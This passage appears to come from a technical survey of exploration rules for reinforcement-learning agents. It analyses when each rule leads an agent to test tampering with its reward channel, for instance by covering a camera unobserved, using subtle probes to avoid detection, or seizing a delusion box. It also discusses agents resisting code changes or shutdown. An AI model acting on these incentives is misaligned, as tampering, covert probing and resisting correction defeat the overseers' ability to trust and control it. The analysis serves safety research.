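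Once every 459 steps, the agent in the worked example now has a 1 percent chance of starting a test, so it works for about 45,000 steps on average before the first one. But the test also lasts much longer, because the algorithm has the agent follow the drawn hypothesis to the end of the period even if the evidence contradicts it. If the first false reading earns 0, the agent still holds up false readings for another 458 steps and loses about 275 points in total, although it learns nothing more after the first step. Designers could avoid most of that loss by having the agent draw again as soon as its current hypothesis fails.

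Keeping a draw for many steps lets Thompson sampling explore a long corridor, but it also lets the agent carry out a long plan to interfere with its rewards. Suppose a test, such as moving a screen into place while nobody is watching, takes ten uninterrupted steps, and each draw has a 1 percent chance of selecting the signal hypothesis. An agent that draws on every step would need to select that hypothesis ten times in a row, which has a probability of 10⁻²⁰. An agent that keeps its draws would attempt the full test with a probability of 1 percent per draw.

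### What the optimality theorem implies

Leike and colleagues prove that this version of Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal, which roughly means that the agent eventually does as well as any agent could from its current situation. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defined two forms of asymptotic optimality. In the strong form, the agent's shortfall in expected future reward goes to zero with certainty. In the weak form, the shortfall averaged over time goes to zero. Leike and colleagues prove a third form, in which the expected shortfall goes to zero. The agent may keep making bad mistakes forever, but they become increasingly rare.

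The theorem mainly assumes that the agent has a countable list of hypotheses, assigns the true one positive prior probability, and updates its beliefs exactly. The environment can be random and partly hidden from the agent, and many of its changes can be irreversible. Because the theorem covers such a wide range of environments, it doesn't indicate how long the agent will take.

An asymptotically optimal agent that takes the signal hypothesis seriously must be certain to test it eventually, whether or not it is true. Suppose the hypothesis is true and the agent has some chance of working forever without running the test. Then it has the same chance of earning 0.6 on every step when it could have earned 1, so its expected shortfall doesn't go to zero and it isn't asymptotically optimal. The agent's experience before the test is the same under both hypotheses, so if it is certain to test when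 the signal hypothesis is true, it is also certain to test when the hypothesis is false.

An example in the paper shows why Thompson sampling behaves this way. An agent can take a safe route worth 1/2 per step or try another route that may have opened at some unknown time. While it stays on the safe route, it sees no evidence against the hypothesis that the other has opened. That hypothesis keeps at least its original probability, so the agent has a constant chance of drawing it until it goes to look. A failed attempt rules out only the opening times up to that point, so the agent keeps coming back to check forever.

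The agent waits an average of 1/*p* draws before running the test. If *p* is one in a million, that is a million draws, which may be longer than the agent will ever run. Designers can therefore expect a low *p* to delay the test. A Bayes-optimal planner never runs the test if it has too few steps left to justify it.

Thompson sampling also escapes the dogmatic prior that Leike and Hutter used to keep a Bayes-optimal agent working forever. If the hell hypothesis has probability 2/3, as before, an agent that samples a hypothesis on every step would ignore the threat a third of the time. If the rest of its beliefs favored the signal hypothesis, it would run the test after three steps on average, which is an advantage if the threat is imaginary but disastrous if it is real.

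The way designers divide the agent's beliefs into hypotheses also matters. Leike and colleagues note that the average of all the agent's beliefs can itself count as a hypothesis. If the designers give this combined hypothesis nearly all the prior probability, a Thompson sampling agent draws it most of the time and then acts as a Bayes-optimal planner would. In the worked example, the same uncertainty could be represented by two hypotheses, one that tampering definitely raises reward and one that it definitely doesn't, or by a single hypothesis that it has a 1 percent chance of doing so. An agent that draws the single hypothesis weighs the expected gain from testing against the expected loss, and doesn't test when it has only 100 steps left.

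The theorem counts reward only from the agent's current position onward, so it doesn't limit how much the agent loses along the way. To show that regret grows more slowly than time, Leike and colleagues also assume that the agent can always recover from its mistakes and that its horizon grows slowly enough. The recovery assumption holds if a test loses the agent one step's reward, but not if it ends in shutdown.

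### Optimism

An optimistic agent doesn't draw its hypothesis at random. It acts on whichever plausible hypothesis promises the most reward. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, defined such an agent for any finite list of deterministic environments, where each action has only one possible result. Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, extended the approach to random environments and to infinite lists. The basic version works as follows:

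1. For every hypothesis on the list, find the best plan and the total reward it would bring.
2. Choose the hypothesis and plan with the highest total.
3. Follow the plan and cross off any hypothesis that the results contradict.
4. Choose again when the results contradict the current hypothesis.

This agent uses no probabilities. In the worked example, it would earn *H* points over *H* steps under the signal hypothesis and 0.6*H* under the world-state hypothesis. The agent runs the test on its first step, no matter how unlikely the signal hypothesis is or how little time remains. If the test fails, it rules out the signal hypothesis and goes to work.

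Sunehag and Hutter prove that the agent eventually acts optimally from its current position if the true environment is on its list of hypotheses. It can fall short of optimal by a given amount on only a limited number of steps, because each serious mistake leads it to reject a hypothesis. This limit grows with the number of hypotheses, so it is too large to be useful for an agent with many independent questions. But if the agent can reject one component of a hypothesis at a time, the limit depends on the number of components, and the twenty yes-or-no questions mentioned earlier have only 40.

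In a random environment, results rarely contradict a hypothesis outright, so the agent needs a rule for when to drop one. In one version, Sunehag and Hutter drop any hypothesis that predicted the agent's record much worse than the best one did. They mention an alternative that amounts to dropping hypotheses with a low posterior probability, and note that the two rules differ only by a constant factor that depends on the prior.

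For the signal hypothesis, that factor determines whether the agent ever tests. As long as the agent only works, both hypotheses predict its record equally well, so the first rule never drops either and the agent tests at once. The second rule also uses the prior. Suppose the agent drops every hypothesis with a probability below some cutoff δ. If *p* is above δ, the agent keeps the signal hypothesis and tests immediately. If *p* is below δ, it never tests, because work can't raise *p*.

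An agent can reach the same result without dropping anything if it ranks plans by an optimistic estimate of what each might earn. For example, with δ at 0.05 it could rank each plan by its 95th percentile, the total that the plan has only a 5 percent chance of exceeding. If *p* is 0.01, the 95th percentile for testing is 0.6(*H* − 1), less than the 0.6*H* from working, so the agent works. If *p* is 0.1, the 95th percentile for testing is *H*, so the agent tests.

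The table compares the rules when *p* is 0.01. The figures for Thompson sampling assume that the agent draws a hypothesis on every step.

| Steps left | Bayes-optimal planner | Thompson sampling | Optimism, δ = 0.001 | Optimism, δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | never tests | 10% chance of testing | tests at once | never tests |
| 100 | never tests | 63% chance of testing | tests at once | never tests |
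| 1,000 | tests at once | over 99.99% chance of testing | tests at once | never tests |

Many optimistic methods become less strict over time, so they lack the simple protection that a fixed cutoff seems to give designers. Russo and colleagues give the formula for a standard one, UCB1, which adds a bonus to each option's average reward. The bonus shrinks as the agent tries the option and grows slowly as time passes, so a neglected option eventually looks attractive. If the camera agent's designers let δ fall similarly, say to 1/*t* after *t* steps, an agent with *p* at 0.01 would run its test just after step 100.

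The protection also depends on whether the agent applies its cutoff to each item separately or to the list as a whole. Russo and colleagues simulated a website that showed each visitor 100 out of 1,000 items and aimed for at least one click. Over 20,000 visits, Thompson sampling lost about 72 clicks compared with the best possible list, while UCB1, an optimistic method, lost about 1,223. They attribute most of the difference to UCB1 assuming that every item had its best plausible value at once, which is almost never true. Tuning improved the optimistic method, and in a smaller version of the problem a tuned version beat Thompson sampling.

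An agent could make the same mistake about a complicated plan for tampering. Suppose the plan has ten independent steps, each with a 20 percent chance of working. The whole plan has about a one in ten million chance of working, so an agent with a cutoff of 0.05 should ignore it. But if the agent applies the cutoff to each step separately, every step passes, and it treats the plan as certain to succeed.

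### Why optimism favors the signal hypothesis

Optimism is biased toward the signal hypothesis because false readings can be higher than accurate ones. The reward an agent can earn by doing its job is limited, since some patients can't be cured and some floors don't stay clean, but a false reading can be as high as the scale allows. Whenever doing the job earns less than the maximum, the signal hypothesis predicts a higher achievable reward than the world-state hypothesis, and an optimistic agent that still considers both plausible will act on the signal hypothesis.

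Sunehag and Hutter defend this kind of preference in general terms. They compare an option worth between 0.7 and 0.8 with one worth between 0.2 and 0.85. If every value in each range is equally likely, the first is worth 0.75 on average and the second 0.525, but an optimist chooses the second because it might be worth 0.85. They argue that this is reasonable for an agent that faces a long series of choices and cannot plan for all of them at once. A bet that looks poor today may prove worthwhile later if the agent can learn its result only by taking it, as is the case with covering the camera.

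An optimist will also give up more reward to run a test than a Bayes-optimal planner would. Sunehag and Hutter describe a line of six positions. The agent starts at the first, where it earns nothing, and loses one point per step in the middle four. At the last, it either earns or loses one point per step. Suppose the two possibilities are equally likely and the discount factor is 0.9. If the last position gives a reward, going there and staying is worth about 3.1 points. If it doesn't, going there and coming back loses about 6.1. A Bayes-optimal planner stays where it is, because the trip loses 1.5 points on average. An optimist sets out, because it considers only the case where it gains 3.1. It would respond in the same way to a test that required giving up a lot of reward in preparation.

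Testing loses its attraction if honest work already yields the maximum reward. If work yields a reward of 1 on every step, the signal hypothesis predicts no higher reward than the world-state hypothesis, and work is one of the best actions under both. The designers then only have to make sure that the agent chooses work when it ties with another action. This also stops Thompson sampling from testing in the worked example.

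Paying almost the maximum isn't enough for either rule. If honest work earned 0.99, a false reading would still be the single best action under the signal hypothesis. Thompson sampling would test as often as before, and so would an optimist. A Bayes-optimal planner, by contrast, responds gradually. If work earns *w* per step, the planner tests when

*p* > *w* / ((1 − *w*)*H* + *w*).

With 1,000 steps left, the threshold rises from 0.0015 when work yields a reward of 0.6 to 0.0089 when it yields 0.9, and to 0.09 when it yields 0.99. A planner with *p* at 0.01 no longer chooses to test once work yields about 0.91.

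Always giving the agent the maximum reward would be hard in practice. An agent that receives a 1 for ordinary work can't learn from its reward how to improve. And if the work sometimes fails through bad luck, a false reading still looks better under the signal hypothesis because it never fails.

### Why neither rule chooses a pure probe

Thompson sampling and optimism only take actions that would be best under some hypothesis. This rules out pure probes, which are worth taking only for the information they give. In the worked example, holding up a reading of 0.5 would earn 0.5 under the signal hypothesis and nothing under the world-state hypothesis, so it would distinguish the two as reliably as a reading of 1. But once the agent has picked a hypothesis, it acts as if that hypothesis were certain, so it places no value on the information.

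Russo and colleagues describe a problem with ten ordinary levers and an extra one that identifies the best of them. Thompson sampling never pulls the extra lever, because that lever can't be the best, so it has to search through the others one by one. Optimism doesn't pull it either, for the same reason. *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling* introduced information-directed sampling partly to address this failure. That method also takes into account how much an action reveals.

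The failure makes an agent with a camera run cruder experiments. Suppose that, if the world-state hypothesis is true, holding up the 1 would certainly get the agent shut down, but nobody would notice a reading slightly lower than usual. With *p* at 0.01 and 1,000 steps left, a Bayes-optimal planner would hold up the 0.5 for one step and switch to the 1 only if the result confirmed the signal hypothesis. Its expected total is 603.4 points, compared with 600 for working throughout. Thompson sampling would sooner or later hold up the 1, and an optimist that kept the signal hypothesis would do so at once, each with a 99 percent chance of getting caught.

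Whether this makes them safer depends on the designers. An agent that makes no secret preparations is easier to catch, and shutting it down after its first attempt may do little harm. But designers who watch only for sudden high readings would be unprepared for an agent that values information for its own sake or plans Bayes-optimally. Thompson sampling also has an exception: if one of the agent's hypotheses leaves open whether tampering increases reward, the best policy under that hypothesis may begin with a pure probe.

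Sunehag and Hutter see the optimist's refusal to probe as a strength. An optimist tests whether a plan is as good as it might be, but doesn't try to find out exactly how bad a poor plan is. They consider agents with separate phases of pure exploration irrational, because such an agent may investigate an option worth at most 0.3 when another is certain to yield at least 0.7. The argument is convincing when trying the poor option gives no information about the others. It doesn't apply to the extra lever or the reading of 0.5, because the agent learns from these poor options which others are good.

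### Tests that cannot be undone

Asymptotic optimality looks less attractive when some mistakes are permanent. An agent that has destroyed itself still counts as optimal, because no policy could do better from that position. Leike and colleagues warn that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, because a trap might contain hidden treasure.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a formal version of this warning. They consider agents that can't rule out any environment a computer program could describe. They first show that if such an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal and a situation comes up infinitely often, the agent will respond to it with every possible plan of any fixed length infinitely often.

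The proof reverses the idea behind the dogmatic prior. Suppose the agent has tried some plan ten times and would never try it again. Some possible environment behaves exactly like the real one until the eleventh attempt, which brings the maximum reward forever. In that environment, the agent would never get this reward, so it wouldn't be asymptotically optimal. The same argument applies after any number of attempts.

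Some plans could destroy the agent. If a plan carries a 1 percent risk each time, the agent has a 37 percent chance of surviving 100 attempts and about a 0.004 percent chance of surviving 1,000. With unlimited attempts, destruction is certain. The agent can avoid this only by losing every recognizable opportunity to destroy itself, which Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. A real-world agent would then lose most of its ability to act, because even ordinary objects can be dangerous. Cohen and colleagues give the example of psychiatric hospitals, which have to worry even about pens.

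The theorem covers any event, including the agent taking control of its own reward channel. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent will therefore either take control of the channel at some point or lose every real chance to do so. One condition of the theorem is that no course of action yields near-maximum reward forever. Control of the channel might break that condition, since an agent that accepts the signal hypothesis and secures its camera may have found such a course. But Cohen and colleagues note that all the asymptotically optimal agents known at the time explore in this way whether or not the condition holds.

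They include Thompson sampling among these agents and describe it as weakly asymptotically optimal, a question Leike and colleagues had left open. The theorem is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents, because it allows the agent to escape if its opportunities become rare enough. This exception doesn't affect the conclusion about a single untested signal hypothesis, because Thompson sampling has a constant chance of drawing that hypothesis until the test happens.

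A Bayes-optimal planner can stop exploring permanently. In an example from the paper, one action always gives a reward of 1/2, and another gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to that time never coming, and considers early times more likely than late ones. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start is worth 0.59 per step on average, against 0.5 for ignoring it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the agent's probability that it will ever give a reward falls to about 1 percent. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent never tries it again. Thompson sampling would keep trying it at longer and longer intervals.

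The same difference would affect an agent that faces a guarded reward channel, where subtler versions of the signal hypothesis survive each failed test. A Bayes-optimal planner will stop testing when the remaining versions are too unlikely to be worth the lost reward or the danger. A Thompson sampling agent will eventually test every version it considers, if it survives long enough. *Exploration Potential* (2016) proposes a measure of how fully an agent has explored that, unlike information gain, takes account of rewards, and proves that exploring enough by this measure is necessary and sufficient for asymptotic optimality. Such a measure lets an agent ignore facts that have no bearing on its reward, but the agent can't avoid testing the source of the reward, because that does bear on it.

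Sunehag and Hutter suggest combining optimism with caution. The agent first rules out every action that would lead to disaster under at least one hypothesis it still considers plausible, and then chooses optimistically among the rest. An agent that thought covering its camera could plausibly lead to shutdown would leave the camera alone. But the method gives no guidance when every action might lead to disaster. In one of their examples, one of two actions leads to the maximum reward forever and the other to the minimum, and the agent cannot tell which is which, so it rules out both even though it has to choose one.

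Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor, handing over control more often when it expects to learn more from watching. They prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor and hands over control less and less often. They also compared it with three asymptotically optimal agents, including Thompson sampling, in a simulated 10-by-10 grid with rewards and permanent traps. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed over control on about 7 percent of steps and earned more reward than its mentor and the other three agents, which explored until they fell into traps. The comparison gave Mentee an advantage, because only Mentee had a mentor who knew where the traps were.

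A mentor who never covers the camera would keep Mentee from tampering while it explores. But the rest of the time, Mentee chooses its own actions to maximize expected reward under its posterior, including the value of anything it might learn. Cohen and colleagues accept that it could still destroy itself this way. With *p* at 0.01 and 1,000 steps left in the worked example, Mentee would run the tampering test on the first step it controlled, however careful its mentor was.

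## Theory with exact posteriors: objectives that reward information

Thompson sampling and optimism assign no value to information, so an agent that uses them learns about its reward channel only as a by-product of acting on a hypothesis. Other designs reward the agent for learning. Some of these agents seek only knowledge, while others weigh what they could learn against the reward they would give up. Both kinds may test their reward channels even when they expect little extra reward from tampering.

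### How much a test teaches

Researchers usually measure uncertainty by its entropy. For two hypotheses with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*, the entropy in bits is

*h*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

The entropy is 0 when the agent is certain and reaches its maximum of 1 when the odds are even. The information gain of an act is the agent's entropy now minus the entropy it expects to have after seeing the result.

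In the worked example, the agent learns which hypothesis is true from a single false reading. The agent's entropy falls to 0 whatever the result, so the information gain of the tampering test equals its entropy before the test, *h*(*p*). This is 1 bit at *p* = 0.5 and 0.081 bits at *p* = 0.01. Ordinary work has zero information gain because both hypotheses predict a reward of 0.6.

The figure for *p* = 0.01 is small because the agent is nearly sure how the test will turn out. A reward of 1 would give 6.6 bits, but the agent expects it only one time in a hundred. A reward of 0 would give about 0.014 bits. The average, weighted by probability, is 0.081 bits.

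A less reliable test provides less information. If the result pointed to the wrong hypothesis 10 percent of the time, a test would provide 0.53 bits instead of 1 when the two hypotheses are equally likely. An agent that treats its record only as a measurement would learn nothing from the test, so curiosity gives it no reason to cover the camera.

### Agents that want only knowledge

*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) proposed an agent with no rewards or teacher, whose only aim is to explore its world as well as possible. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, defined a version for worlds with randomness. It plans ahead like AIXI, but maximizes expected information gain instead of expected reward. They showed that it learns to predict even the consequences of actions it does not take.

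Such an agent would run the tampering test in the worked example at any *p* strictly between 0 and 1, because it learns something from the test and nothing from work. It would run the test even with a single step left, whereas a Bayes-optimal planner at *p* = 0.01 would need at least 149 steps left. Raising the reward for honest work to the maximum removes a planner's incentive to run the test, but has no effect on this agent because it ignores reward.

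The test competes with other things the agent could learn. Suppose the agent has 100 steps left and can choose among 200 one-step experiments on other subjects, each worth 0.1 bits. At *p* = 0.01 it would never test its reward channel, because it would learn more from any of the other experiments.

The threat of shutdown also changes when the agent runs the test. Suppose a failed test is certain to get the agent switched off, and it could still learn 10 bits elsewhere. Testing first is then worth about 0.18 bits in expectation, while testing last is worth 10.08. Orseau and colleagues prove that their agent avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, and it would treat this test as a trap while it had other things to learn. Once it had learned everything else, it would lose nothing by being switched off, so it would run the test.

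A knowledge-seeking agent will also use a pure probe. Holding up a reading of 0.5 or 0.1 separates the hypotheses as well as holding up a 1, so each is worth 0.081 bits and the agent has no preference among them. If only the 1 would get it switched off, the agent would choose 0.5 or 0.1.

Once the agent knows the answer, it has no further use for the false reading. This is its main difference from an agent that maximizes reward, which would keep tampering forever if the signal hypothesis turned out to be true. But it has no interest in working either. In simulations in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017), a knowledge-seeker with nothing left to learn wandered at random. If the agent in the worked example did the same, it would hold up false readings on half of its remaining steps.

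### Surprise is a poor substitute for knowledge

Information gain is hard to compute. A simpler objective that looks similar is to seek out observations the agent considered improbable. Aslanides and colleagues describe two such agents, both due to Orseau. If an agent assigned an observation probability ξ, its reward for seeing it is −ξ in one design and −log ξ in the other.

In a deterministic world, an agent that already knew the truth could predict everything, so any surprise must come from the agent's ignorance. Seeking surprise and seeking knowledge therefore lead to the same behavior. With randomness, they can lead to different behavior. For example, each toss of a coin the agent knows is fair gives 1 bit of surprise but no information gain.

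At *p* = 0.01, an agent that seeks surprise would therefore prefer tossing a coin, which gives 1 bit of surprise, to testing its reward channel, which gives only 0.081 bits on average. Even at *p* = 0.5, the test gives 1 bit only once, while the coin gives that much on every toss. A screen that shows one of 1,024 random patterns at each step would give 10 bits per step, and an agent that found one might never look at anything else. Aslanides and colleagues call this getting "hooked on noise". A source of noise could keep such an agent away from its reward channel, but it would also keep the agent away from everything else.

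The agent of Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter does not have this weakness, because noise doesn't change its beliefs about which hypothesis is true.

### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) considers what different agents would do if they could control their own inputs. Every observation passes through a "delusion box" before it reaches the agent. The box initially leaves observations unchanged, but at each step the agent both acts in the outside world and writes a program for the box, which can replace the incoming observation with anything the agent chooses.

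An agent that maximizes reward would set the box to deliver a reward of 1 forever. Let *P* be the probability it assigns to having such a box, and *r̄* the reward it expects per step if it has one but doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least *P* per step. Not using it is worth at most *P r̄* + (1 − *P*), which assumes the agent earns the maximum reward in a world with no box. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, when *P* exceeds 1/(2 − *r̄*), or about 0.71 if *r̄* is 0.6.

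This threshold is much higher than those in the worked example because Ring and Orseau compare permanent choices, whereas a planner can try tampering for one step and then go back to work. Their agent also faces less uncertainty than the agent with the camera. Its reward is part of its observation by definition, so it is certain that it should maximize the signal and unsure only whether it can alter it.

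An agent whose goal is to see certain observations would also use the box, to produce those observations. An agent that tries to predict its inputs correctly would use the box to make them trivial to predict, cutting itself off from the world.

Ring and Orseau argue that, by contrast, the optimal knowledge-seeking agent "will not consistently use the delusion box". This agent wants its observations to rule out as many possible worlds as they can. It wrote the program for the box, so it can predict what the box will produce, and the most it can learn from using it is that its world contains a delusion box. Many possible worlds contain one, and the agent can tell them apart only by looking outside the box.

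The word "consistently" allows for a test. An agent that didn't yet know whether it had a box could try using one once to find out, then stop, as the knowledge-seeker does in the worked example.

The argument is suggestive, but Ring and Orseau present it informally, not as a theorem. It concerns an ideal agent that already knows how its world works, and they expect, but do not prove, that a learning agent would behave similarly. The agent's objective also rewards surprise, which is harmless here because they assume a world without randomness. In a noisy world, the same agent could set the box to pass through the most random part of its observation and discard the rest. It would then permanently tamper with its own inputs, though not to raise its reward.

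Ring and Orseau then let the world read and rewrite the agent's code. With a delusion box, the reward-maximizing agent already gets the highest reward at every step, so the only thing that can go wrong is a change to its code. They argue that, in a simplified case, the ideal version of this agent behaves exactly like one whose only aim is to survive. The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its code, because it can't choose informative actions once that code is lost, but survival alone doesn't achieve its goal. They suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the most suitable design for artificial general intelligence.

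That recommendation is hard to accept as it stands. Seeking knowledge removes the incentive to settle into permanent tampering in their deterministic world, but the agent still has a reason to resist anyone who tries to change or stop it, and nothing motivates it to do the work its designers want.

### Reward plus a bonus for information

A more practical design keeps the reward and adds a bonus for information. The agent chooses the act with the highest sum of expected reward and β times information gain, where β is the amount of reward the agent would give up for one bit. If it looks only one step ahead, work in the worked example scores 0.6 and the tampering test scores *p* + β*h*(*p*). It runs the test when

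β > (0.6 − *p*) / *h*(*p*).

At *p* = 0.01, β must exceed 0.59/0.081, or about 7.3, so the agent would have to value one bit of information as highly as twelve steps of honest work. At *p* = 0.5, a β just over 0.1 is enough.

Planning ahead lowers the β required, because the agent also counts the extra reward it could collect later if the signal hypothesis is true. With *p* at 0.01, an agent that plans over its remaining steps needs a β of 6.9 with 10 steps left and 2.4 with 100. With 1,000 steps left, it runs the test without any bonus. After the test, the bonus is gone and the agent acts on reward alone.

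An agent that looks one step ahead and never randomizes will either test immediately or not at all. *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling* illustrates this with a gambler who has one lever that pays out half the time and another that pays out either three quarters or one quarter of the time. Pulling the first lever teaches the gambler nothing, so a gambler whose rule depends only on the current probabilities will pull it forever after pulling it once. Honest work corresponds to the first lever in the worked example, so an agent whose β is slightly too low will never test its reward channel.

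The bonus can also lead an agent to investigate things that don't matter. In another of Russo and Van Roy's examples, an agent chooses which of a website's products to show a customer, who picks a favorite from the selection. The customer's favorite product overall is worth 1, the next best 1/2, the next 1/3 and so on, but the agent doesn't know the order. It should show everything every time, since the customer will then always find the favorite. An agent with an information bonus shows everything once, then removes the favorite to find out what comes second, then removes that too, and so on. With 1,000 products and a bonus of 0.1 per bit, it shows 70 inferior selections in a row and loses about 66 points.

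The same thing can happen with a reward channel. If honest work already earns the maximum reward of 1, an agent that uses Bayes-optimal planning, Thompson sampling or optimism has no reason to test the channel. But the tampering test still has an information gain of 0.081 bits at *p* = 0.01, so an agent with a β above about 12.3 would run it.

Bonuses of this form also appear outside idealized agents. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling* (2025) presents algorithms that maximize expected value plus a term for how much the agent will learn about its environment from human feedback. Their regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of episodes. If such an agent had hypotheses that made different predictions about what altered feedback would look like, it would also earn the bonus by altering the feedback.

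### Exploring in bursts

BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore designed, keeps the two objectives apart. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, describe it as AIXI with a knowledge-seeking component grafted on. In the version that Aslanides and colleagues set out, the agent repeats these steps:

1. Work out the most information it could expect to gain by exploring.
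2. If this is above a threshold ε, act as a pure knowledge-seeker for one effective horizon.
3. Otherwise, take the Bayes-optimal action.
4. Lower ε gradually toward zero.

The falling threshold guarantees a test. Work never changes *p*, so at *p* = 0.01 a test would still provide 0.081 bits when ε drops below that value. If ε is 1/*t* at step *t*, this happens at step 13.

BayesExp also tests very unlikely hypotheses sooner than the other rules do. At *p* = one in a million, the test has an expected information gain of about 0.00002 bits, and BayesExp runs it at around step 47,000. Thompson sampling would take a million draws on average, and an optimist with a cutoff of 1/*t* would take a million steps. This is because the information gain for a small *p* is roughly *p* multiplied by the logarithm of 1/*p*, which is larger than *p*.

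Once a burst starts, the agent ignores reward and seeks only knowledge until the burst ends, so it may use a pure probe. With a discount factor of 0.99, the burst at step 13 lasts 256 steps, but the agent learns all it can about the two hypotheses on the first step. If it then chooses at random between work and false readings, and the world-state hypothesis is true, it loses about 77 points over the burst. Leike and colleagues contrast these bursts with Thompson sampling, whose exploration is more closely tied to reward.

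BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal, like Thompson sampling. Cohen and colleagues observe that exploration based on information is among the few known methods that work in general environments. They also mention Inq, an agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal under ordinary discounting. Their warning that guaranteed exploration ends in destruction or incapacitation therefore also applies to agents designed to seek information.

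The ideal version of BayesExp also cannot be computed. Leike and Hutter show that it depends on policies that, in general, no program can find even in the limit, where it may revise its answer any number of times before settling on the right one. They construct a variant that a program can find in the limit and that is still weakly asymptotically optimal, though there is no general way to tell when the program has reached the right answer.

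*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2014) analyzes a different BayesExp for a finite list of hypotheses, all with the same initial probability. The agent explores when a hypothesis's predictions differ enough from its own average prediction. With two hypotheses, the signal hypothesis predicts with certainty that a false reading earns a reward of 1, while the average gives that reward a probability of one half. This gap is far above any reasonable threshold, so the agent tests at once. Starting the signal hypothesis at *p* = 0.01 wouldn't protect the channel either, because a less likely hypothesis differs more from the average, and the gap would grow to 0.99.

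This version explores only with plans that are best under some plausible hypothesis or under the agent's beliefs as a whole. It won't hold up a reading of 0.5 unless a Bayes-optimal planner would. Lattimore and Hutter also bound how many times the agent can fall seriously short, which asymptotic results don't. The bound is very loose for a small problem. With two hypotheses, a discount factor of 0.99 and 90 percent confidence, it allows about 265 million steps on which the agent falls short by more than a tenth of the maximum value. They prove that on some carefully chosen lists of hypotheses, no algorithm could do much better.

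### Information-directed sampling

Russo and Van Roy's information-directed sampling has no bonus or threshold for designers to set. At each step, the agent chooses the probabilities of its actions so as to minimize

(expected regret)² / (information gain).

The regret covers only the current step. The information gain measures what the agent learns about which action is best, so facts that couldn't change its choice add nothing to it. In the website example, the agent knows from the start that it should show everything, so it never experiments.

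Applied to the worked example, the rule gives an exact probability of testing. An agent that knew the truth would earn 1 if the signal hypothesis were true and 0.6 otherwise. Working falls short of this by 0.4 with probability *p*, so its expected regret is 0.4*p*. Testing falls short by 0.6 with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected regret is 0.6(1 − *p*). If the agent tests with probability *q*, its expected regret is

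(1 − *q*) × 0.4*p* + *q* × 0.6(1 − *p*) = 0.4*p* + *q*(0.6 − *p*).

Only the test is informative, so the expected information gain is *q* *h*(*p*). The agent therefore minimizes

(0.4*p* + *q*(0.6 − *p*))² / (*q* *h*(*p*)).

Setting the derivative with respect to *q* to zero gives 2*q*(0.6 − *p*) = 0.4*p* + *q*(0.6 − *p*), and so

*q* = 0.4*p* / (0.6 − *p*).

At *p* = 0.01, the agent tests with a probability of about 0.7 percent per step, compared with 1 percent for Thompson sampling. When *p* is more than 3/7, the formula gives a probability above 1, and the agent always tests.

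The entropy *h*(*p*) drops out of the answer because only one act is informative. The amount of information matters only when the agent has to choose between experiments. Here the agent tests just often enough that the extra regret from testing equals the regret it would have had from working all the time.

| *p* | Information gain (bits) | β needed, one step ahead | Thompson sampling, chance per step | Information-directed sampling, chance per step |
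|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 53 | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| 0.01 | 0.081 | 7.3 | 1% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 1.1 | 10% | 8% |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 50% | 100% |

With 1,000 steps and *p* = 0.01, information-directed sampling earns an expected 602.8 points, slightly less than Thompson sampling's 603.0. Russo and Van Roy prove that information-directed sampling always has the lower ratio of squared regret to information, but a lower ratio at each step doesn't guarantee more reward in every problem. Information-directed sampling did outperform Thompson sampling in their simulations of several standard bandit problems.

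The two rules differ more when honest work earns a high reward. If work earns *w* per step, an agent using information-directed sampling tests with probability (1 − *w*)*p*/(*w* − *p*) at each step. At *w* = 0.99 and *p* = 0.01, it tests about once in 9,800 steps, while Thompson sampling still tests once in a hundred. Designers who can set the reward for honest work near the maximum could therefore delay the test much longer under information-directed sampling.

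The rule offers no such protection when a failed test leads to shutdown. Because the rule counts only the current step's regret, the agent tests as often as it would if failure did not lead to shutdown. If the world-state hypothesis is true and 1,000 steps remain, the agent earns about 88 points on average before the designers switch it off, instead of 600.

Russo and Van Roy compare their method, information-directed sampling, with the knowledge gradient, which values an observation by how much it is expected to improve the agent's next decision, multiplied by the number of steps left. In the worked example, a test improves later decisions by 0.4*p* per step on average, and the knowledge gradient tests at exactly the same threshold as a Bayes-optimal planner. The knowledge gradient fails when the agent needs several results before it would change its mind. Suppose the gambler with two levers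 gives the unfamiliar one at most a one in four chance of being better. A single payout would not make the gambler switch, so the knowledge gradient gives the first pull no value and never makes it. A noisy reward channel could stop this kind of agent from ever starting a series of tests. Information-directed sampling would still start one, because each result gives it some information.

### Actions that reveal without paying

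Thompson sampling and optimism never pull the extra lever, which reveals which of the ten ordinary levers is best. Information-directed sampling chooses pulls to minimize the ratio of squared expected regret to information gain. At the start, this ratio is 1.73 for an ordinary lever (expected regret 0.9, information gain 0.47 bits) and 0.22 for the extra lever (expected regret 0.85, information gain 3.32 bits). The agent therefore pulls the extra lever first and the best ordinary lever from then on.

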